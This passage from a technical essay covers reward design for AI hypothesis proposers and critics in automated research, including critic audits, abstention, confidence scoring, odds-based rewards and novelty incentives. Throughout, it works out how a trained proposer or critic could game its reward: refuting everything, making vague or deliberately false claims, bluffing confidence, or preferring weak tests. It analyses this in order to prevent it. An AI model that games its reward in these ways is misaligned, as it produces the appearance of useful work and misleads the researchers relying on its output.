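Waiting for later experiments to show whether the critic was right introduces a less obvious bias. Suppose a critic judges 1,000 bold claims, of which 100 are true, and refutes 40 of the true ones and 810 of the false ones. The laboratory tests the 150 survivors and finds that 90 are false. Nobody tests the refuted claims, so the 40 false refutations are never discovered. If the critic's reward depends on the tested claims, it is penalized only for false approvals, and training will make it refute more.

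To correct this, the laboratory has to retest a random sample of the refuted claims. Retesting a tenth of them would take 85 more experiments and uncover about four true claims. Each of these should count ten times in the critic's reward, to represent the true claims that weren't retested. Four examples are few to learn from, and the experiments cost money, so in practice the critic would need to train mainly on planted hypotheses. The random retests would be used to check that it behaves the same way on real ones.

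### A third verdict

Some false refutations happen because the critic has only two verdicts. If a weak study detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a critic that treats each miss as a refutation will wrongly refute 70% of true claims. With a third verdict, it could mark those claims "unresolved" instead.

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web. A Searcher proposes candidate answers, and a critic called the Falsifier looks for evidence against each one and returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". The Falsifier also lists any conditions in the question that it could not check, and the system searches for those next. An uncertain verdict therefore leads to more work on the candidate instead of rejecting it.

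The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and on how much each step contributed, so rejecting a hypothesis is not rewarded in itself. The full system averaged 64.7 points on five benchmarks, compared with 52.8 without the Falsifier. Dou and colleagues did not test a version with only two verdicts, so the value of the "uncertain" verdict is unknown. Their questions also have published answers, whereas resolving an uncertain hypothesis in a laboratory may take another experiment.

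*Propose, Critique, Falsify* shows that critics can use a third verdict to avoid committing. A designer could discourage this by giving the critic 1 point for a correct verdict, deducting 4 for a wrong one and giving 0 for "unresolved". By the same arithmetic as Chow's threshold, the critic should then commit only when it is at least 80% sure. But it is already 90% sure that an untested claim with p = 0.10 is false, so it would still refute bold claims without testing them.

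A rule based on the strength of the test avoids this. For example, the critic could return "refuted" if the result is at least five times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, "survived" if it is at least five times as probable when the claim is true, and "unresolved" otherwise. With a test that detects 90% of real effects, a negative result might have a probability of 0.95 if the claim is false and 0.10 if it is true, a ratio of 9.5, so the critic refutes the claim. In the weak study, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.70, a ratio of only 1.4, so the claim stays unresolved. The rule doesn't use the background forecast, so surprising and expected claims need the same evidence.

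The proposer should get zero reward for an unresolved claim, the same as for abstaining. If it got more, it could gain reward by making vague claims that no test would settle. The designer should also count unresolved verdicts separately for the expected and surprising hypotheses in the audit. Suppose a critic used to refute 40 of 100 surprising but true hypotheses and now leaves all 40 unresolved. It no longer penalises the proposer for them, but the laboratory still has not learned that they are true.

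## Changing the reward so that bold hypotheses are worth proposing

Once an audit has found no fault with the critic, the designer can change the proposer's reward. Reducing the penalty for refuted claims or increasing the reward for improbable successes can bring bold claims back, but each change also gives the proposer a new way to earn reward without producing anything useful. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, mathematics and machine-learning research, so the effect on a proposer facing a refuting critic has to be worked out partly by calculation.

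### Softening or delaying the penalty

The simplest change is to lower λ. In the running example, a safe claim earns 1 if it survives, and an unsupported bold claim earns 8. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the bold claim's average reward to 1.07, above the safe claim's 0.86. But a claim that the proposer knows to be false then earns 0.35 on average, which is better than abstaining. Lowering λ also achieves nothing if every surviving claim earns the same reward.

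A designer can also start with a mild penalty and increase it later, much as Manso's contracts tolerate early failure. The tested example is KARL, which Gao and colleagues built to teach question-answering models when to say "I don't know". For half of the questions in its first stage, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a group of responses to one of these questions contains only errors and abstentions, they all receive 0, so the group cannot push the model towards abstaining.

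The other half use a reward that depends on the group. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors lose 1. The second stage uses this reward for every question.

Gao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and varied the share of first-stage questions that carried the simple reward. The last column below shows each version's score, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error.

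| First-stage questions with the simple reward | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Points per hundred questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 22.0 |
| 25% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 20.3 |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| 75% | 39.3% | 13.7% | 25.6 |
| 100% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 11.0 |

Going from 0% to 50% added 6.7 correct answers and 2.7 wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. But the 25% version scored worse than the 0% version, so differences of a few points may be chance. The result in the bottom row is less likely to be chance. After a first stage that never rewarded abstaining, the model had stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. A designer who removes the penalty completely may be unable to restore caution later.

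A delay helps a proposer only if well-supported bold claims are still its best choice under the final penalty. Otherwise the delay only postpones timidity. Even with a well-chosen final penalty, a proposer that is still bold on every question when the penalty arrives may switch to making only timid claims, as in the earlier example at λ = 2. It therefore has to learn during the mild period which questions warrant a bold claim. Mixing the two rewards from the start, as KARL does, may give it some practice. When to switch is guesswork, since Gao and colleagues used a fixed schedule and left a switch based on the model's progress to future work.

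KARL's group-dependent rule could be adapted to hypotheses so that safe claims lose reward whenever a bold claim in the same group survives the critic. A critic that misses some false claims would undermine this rule. If a group contains four false bold claims and the critic misses each with probability 0.10, at least one survives 34% of the time, and the safe claims would then lose reward because of a false one.

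Another approach keeps the penalty but controls where the lost probability goes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that when training makes an error less likely, it raises the underlying scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If a model gives a safe continuation a 60% probability and a bold one 2%, the safe one's score rises thirty times as much. Penalising one refuted claim can therefore make other bold claims rarer, even ones the critic has never seen.

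After each error, their method also pulls the model towards the eight next tokens (words or parts of words) that were most likely under the original model, excluding the token under penalty. On mathematics benchmarks, it improved pass@1 by up to 6% over training with the usual KL anchor, and recovered 1.5–3.3% in pass@k that standard training tends to lose. The pull cannot make the model bolder than the original, and some of the tokens it restores will belong to safe claims.

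### Scoring confidence and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues propose a larger change, which takes the decision to abstain out of training. The model must answer every question and report a probability c that its answer is right. Developers apply the strict threshold only after training, when they decide which answers to release.

The report earns a Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

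score = 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average score is highest when c = q, so honesty is the best policy. At that point it equals 1 − q(1 − q).

Used alone, this score has a perverse effect. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so averages 0.79, but it could score 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of zero. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward α for each correct answer, which gives

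average reward for an honest report = αq + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + (α − 1)q + q².

When α is above 1, the reward always rises with q, so the model gains by being right more often. They used α = 2.

A compulsory report avoids the earlier collapse because no factor makes the reward's push and the anchor's pull vanish together. Coverage is the share of questions on which the reported confidence cleared the threshold. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

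The threshold has to stay out of the training reward. When Che and colleagues gave every report below the threshold the same score, the learned confidence moved to the threshold and stayed there. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a trained probe, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state it in words. Their claims cover only answers that a program can grade.

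Unlike a question-answering model, a proposer chooses its own claims, so it can favor safe ones. With α = 2 and a perfect critic, a safe claim with q = 0.95 earns an average reward of 2.85, while a well-supported bold claim with q = 0.40 earns 1.56. If applied unchanged, the repair would stop a proposer from falling silent but would still teach it to be timid.

One way round this is to pay only for improvement on the background forecast f:

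gain = (Y − f)² − (Y − c)².

For an honest report, the average gain is (q − f)². A claim that the proposer's evidence raises from 5% to 40% gains 0.1225, while a safe claim raised from 95% to 97% gains 0.0004. A proposer that bluffs by reporting 40% for a claim with a 5% chance of being true loses 0.1225 on average. Che and colleagues did not test this version, and it depends heavily on the forecaster. If the forecaster gives 30% to a claim that every specialist knows is false, the proposer can gain 0.09 by reporting zero.

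The laboratory can then apply its strict threshold to publication, after the tests, instead of to proposals. Suppose it publishes only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true. A bold claim with p = 0.40 is far below that threshold when proposed. If it survives the first critic from the earlier examples, its probability rises to 86%. If it also survives a second independent test of the same quality, its probability rises to 98%, which is high enough to publish.

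### Paying survivors according to their improbability

A bookmaker's odds offer a more direct way to reward boldness. If a claim has a background forecast of f, fair odds pay (1 − f)/f when it survives and take 1 when the critic refutes it. For f = 0.02 the payment is 49. A proposer that knows nothing beyond the background forecast breaks even against a perfect critic:

0.02 × 49 − 0.98 × 1 = 0.

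Now suppose the critic never refutes a true claim but misses 10% of false ones. The same claim survives with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118, so the uninformed proposer expects

0.118 × 49 − 0.882 × 1 = 4.90.

In general, this unearned profit is the critic's miss rate multiplied by the odds, m(1 − f)/f, so it grows as claims become more absurd. With a forecast of one in a thousand, a random guess earns about 100 on average, so a proposer trained on these rewards would learn to look for the least believable claims.

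Setting the odds on survival, which is what the critic observes, fixes the problem. A claim with no special support survives with probability 0.118, so the payment should be 0.882/0.118, or 7.47. The table compares three claims, each with a background forecast of 0.02.

| What the proposer knows | Survival probability | Average reward, odds set on truth | Average reward, odds set on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
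| The claim is false | 0.100 | +4.00 | −0.15 |
| Nothing beyond the background forecast | 0.118 | +4.90 | 0 |
| Evidence that makes the claim 40% likely | 0.460 | +22.00 | +2.90 |

Under survival odds, a safe claim earns about 0.02 if the proposer's evidence raises its probability from 95% to 97%. The well-supported bold claim is therefore by far the best option, and the proposer has no reason to make wild guesses.

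Basing rewards on survival odds also limits how much a bold claim can earn. Even the most absurd claim survives this critic a tenth of the time, so the reward can never exceed 9. If the critic missed only 1% of false claims, a claim with a forecast of 0.02 could safely earn about 33. A stricter critic therefore allows a larger reward for bold claims under this scheme, whereas it made the safe claim more attractive in the earlier calculation with fixed rewards.

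To set these odds, the designer needs to know how often claims at each level of boldness survive the critic. The planted hypotheses from the audit can supply these rates, but an average rate is not enough. If the critic misses 30% of false claims in one area of the field but the odds assume 10%, an uninformed proposer earns 1.66 per claim there, and training will steer it toward that area. A proposer with access to a recent paper that the forecaster has not seen could also collect long odds for repeating the paper's findings.

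Fair odds also favour long shots. With a perfect critic, evidence that raises a claim's probability from 2% to 6% earns 2.0 on average, while evidence that raises it from 50% to 90% earns only 0.8, even though the first claim is still very likely false. The Brier gain reverses the order, giving 0.0016 for the first claim and 0.16 for the second. Fair odds therefore suit a laboratory that can cheaply test the claims that survive criticism. If each follow-up is expensive, the Brier gain is more suitable.

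GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel these odds, just as it can cancel a fixed bonus for boldness. A designer who uses the odds should therefore subtract the group's mean but leave out the division.

### Paying for surprise

Rewards based on odds go only to claims that survive. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards any result that reverses a language model's judgment of a hypothesis, whether from true to false or from false to true. The system explores a dataset by proposing hypotheses and writing code to test them. Before each test, it asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, and it asks again after showing the model the result. The result counts as a surprise if the model's estimated probability that the hypothesis is true crosses 50%.

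Suppose the system asks ten times before the test and ten times after it. It estimates the initial belief from the first ten answers and the updated belief from all twenty. If eight of the first ten answers were "true", the belief crosses 50% only if at most two of the second ten are. If all of the first ten were "true", the second ten must all be "false". The strongest beliefs are therefore the hardest to overturn, yet in the search, a move from 55% to 45% counts as much as a larger move across 50%. A proposer trained on this reward could do well by choosing hypotheses whose initial belief is close to 50%.

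Agarwal and colleagues used the reward to guide a search, not to train the model. The search arranges hypotheses in a tree and expands branches that have produced many surprises or that it has rarely visited. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets.

They also compared the belief-shift reward with three based on asking a model whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. People with graduate training in science or engineering found 67% of the hypotheses from the belief-shift reward surprising, compared with 11%, 15% and 21% for the other three. This is good evidence that measuring a change of belief works better than asking for an opinion when the goal is to find surprising hypotheses. But the same people gave almost identical ratings for interest and usefulness under all four rewards.

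More of the surprises went from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way. A refutation penalty would treat these results as failures, even though it is valuable to learn that a textbook claim fails a sound test. Rewarding surprise gives credit for such results, so the proposer has no reason to avoid hypotheses that might be refuted.

A proposer trained on surprise has a reason to prefer weak tests. Suppose everyone considers a claim 95% likely, and a test reports a nonexistent effect 5% of the time. If the test detects 90% of real effects, it finds nothing in about 14% of cases. If it detects only 30%, it finds nothing in about 71%. A model that takes each negative result at face value will be surprised five times as often by the weaker test. People who checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset judged about 98% of the experiments valid, but they looked at whether each experiment was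 feasible and relevant and whether the code carried it out, and a weak test could meet those criteria. The proposer would need a critic that also rejects tests with little chance of detecting a real effect. The model whose beliefs are measured should stay fixed and separate from the proposer, or the proposer could learn to start with beliefs that are easy to overturn.

### Rewarding the best of a batch

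Training on the best result in a batch suits a laboratory that needs one good hypothesis and can discard the rest. For tasks with only success or failure, the objective is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the success rate of a single attempt, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 8, the multiplier is about 7.5 when p is 1% and about 0.06 when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on tasks where success is rare and gives very little weight to those the model already solves half the time.

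When successes have different values, the designer can credit each hypothesis with what it adds to the batch's best result. Suppose a batch contains seven safe claims worth 1 each and one bold claim worth 8. If the bold claim survives, it raises the best result from 1 to 8 and gets 7 points of credit. If the critic refutes it, the best result is still 1 and the bold claim is not penalized. Each safe claim gets almost no credit, because another safe claim would have given the same result.

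This objective magnifies the critic's mistakes. A proposer could deliberately fill a batch of eight with false claims, and a critic that misses one false claim in ten would pass at least one of them 57% of the time. The table shows the average highest reward for three kinds of batch against the first critic, with and without a second independent test of every claim that passes.

| Batch of eight | After one test | After a second test of survivors |
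|---|---|---|
| Safe claims | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bold claims, each with a 10% chance of being true | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Bold claims the proposer knows to be false | 4.6 | 0.6 |

With the second test, deliberate falsehoods earn less reward than safe claims, while honest long shots still earn much more. The test also adds little work, because on average fewer than two claims per batch of bold ones reach it. But the two tests' errors have to be independent. A critic that misreads a claim once may well misread it again, so the retest should use new data or a different critic.

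The program-writing experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is encouraging, but its reward came from a timer rather than a critic. Training for the best result in a batch can also require many more samples, so a designer who can run only a few experiments may do better to train for the average result and generate larger batches after training.

### Asking for novelty

A designer can also encourage unfamiliar ideas without changing the reward for hypotheses that survive criticism, most simply by asking for them in the prompt. The prompt in *ExperiGen*, the social-science system from February 2026 described in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, tells the generator to propose plausible hypotheses that differ from those the system has already validated. Removing the request for novelty cut the number of statistically significant hypotheses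 from 18 to 10 on a dataset of news headlines and from 16 to 9 on one of deceptive reviews. The hypotheses' accuracy in predicting outcomes on new data also fell, from 65.2% to 62.1% for headlines and from 85.1% to 79.6% for reviews.

Showing the generator its earlier findings was not enough. It found 10 and 9 significant hypotheses with the list but no instruction, and 11 and 10 with neither the list nor the instruction. The instruction worked in a system where every hypothesis still had to pass a statistical test, so the generator could not satisfy it with nonsense. It increased diversity within a run, since new hypotheses were compared with the system's own and not with the literature.

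A stricter approach is to filter out unsurprising methods, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026 to reopen their automated researchers' search on two faults, sycophancy and power seeking. Their filter admitted only methods that a judge with web search scored above 60 out of 100 for surprise, defined as how unlikely a researcher would be to think of the method, given the literature. A rejected proposal used up one attempt, and the automated researchers could try again as often as they liked.

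The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the target benchmarks, the filtered run beat the unrestricted one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. In simulated conversations, however, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the unrestricted one at every conversation length, while the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the unrestricted one and barely better than no training. The filter does not have to reduce performance, but the experiment has two faults and its results conflict, so it cannot show that novelty usually helps.

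The filter's advantage may be that it acts on every proposal. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started each team of five researchers with either one shared human idea or five different ones. The different ideas made the early methods more varied (an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, entropy was about 0.4 bits in both kinds of team, which is close to using a single family of methods, and the varied start had not improved the results.

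Any novelty reward based on reading an idea encourages the proposer to rewrite old ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes a blind comparison of 26 pairs, each containing an idea as researchers had carried it out and an untested rewrite. A judge that saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Penalties for repeated wording, such as the one Si and colleagues tried, have a similar weakness. Giving more weight to neglected categories of idea, as DAPS does, is harder to exploit by rewording but doesn't encourage boldness.

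Making ideas more novel can also make them less feasible. The clearest measurement comes from *LDC*, in which Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to generate machine-learning ideas with separate controls for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. As they turned up the novelty control, GPT-4 scored the ideas as follows.

| Novelty control | Novelty score | Feasibility score |
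|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

The first increase reduced feasibility without increasing novelty. If the critic refutes ideas because they are impractical, adding a strong novelty bonus without changing λ may only produce more refutations.

The trade-off is not fixed, however. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to adjust the controls sentence by sentence, so that the model could emphasise novelty in the method and feasibility in the experimental plan. Human experts rated the resulting ideas 5.7 for novelty and 6.4 for feasibility, compared with 5.2 and 5.7 for ideas from the same model without the controls. The feasibility scores are predictions, because the experts judged written ideas that nobody had tested. The result suggests asking a proposer for a surprising claim and an ordinary way to test it.

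A quota is the bluntest option. The designer could ask for a claim with a background forecast below 10% in half of the prompts, and compare these bold claims only with each other, not with safe ones, when calculating advantages. Training could then teach the proposer which bold claims are better without teaching it to avoid them all. Like the compulsory confidence report, a quota removes the option that the model would otherwise fall back on. The proposer could fill the quota with random guesses, but the designer would notice, because such claims would survive no more often than their background forecasts and the critic's miss rate predict. A quota needs no new reward scheme, but it is untested.

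### Which change to try first

If the monitoring or the audit found that the critic refutes sound but surprising claims, or that its reward encourages it to refute everything, the designer should fix the critic before changing the proposer's reward. Otherwise, larger rewards for boldness would magnify the critic's errors.

If the critic is fair and the copy trained at λ = 0 stayed bold while the penalised copy did not, the penalty is the likely cause. The designer should first lower λ, which takes one line of code, and then try a gradual schedule that mixes mild and strict rewards from the start. If both copies became timid, changing λ will probably not help. The designer should instead remove the division by the standard deviation, and then reward surviving hypotheses at survival odds, or by the Brier gain if follow-up experiments are expensive.

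Sometimes a proposer stops making bold claims even though well-supported bold claims receive more reward on average than safe ones. The reward is then already right and the fault is in the training, so a quota for bold claims or a compulsory confidence report is a better choice than a larger reward. Either measure has to begin while the proposer still makes some bold claims, because training cannot reward claims the proposer never makes.

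Best-of-batch training is worth considering when a proposer's average reward is good but its best results have stopped improving, provided the laboratory can retest the surviving hypotheses. If the proposer's claims are bold enough but keep repeating the same few ideas, an instruction to be novel takes almost no effort to add and is worth trying before a filter.

These changes interact, so the designer should introduce them one at a time and compare several runs with and without each. For example, combining survival odds with a best-of-batch objective would reward long shots twice, and a proposer trained on both could stop proposing moderately probable claims that are worth testing.
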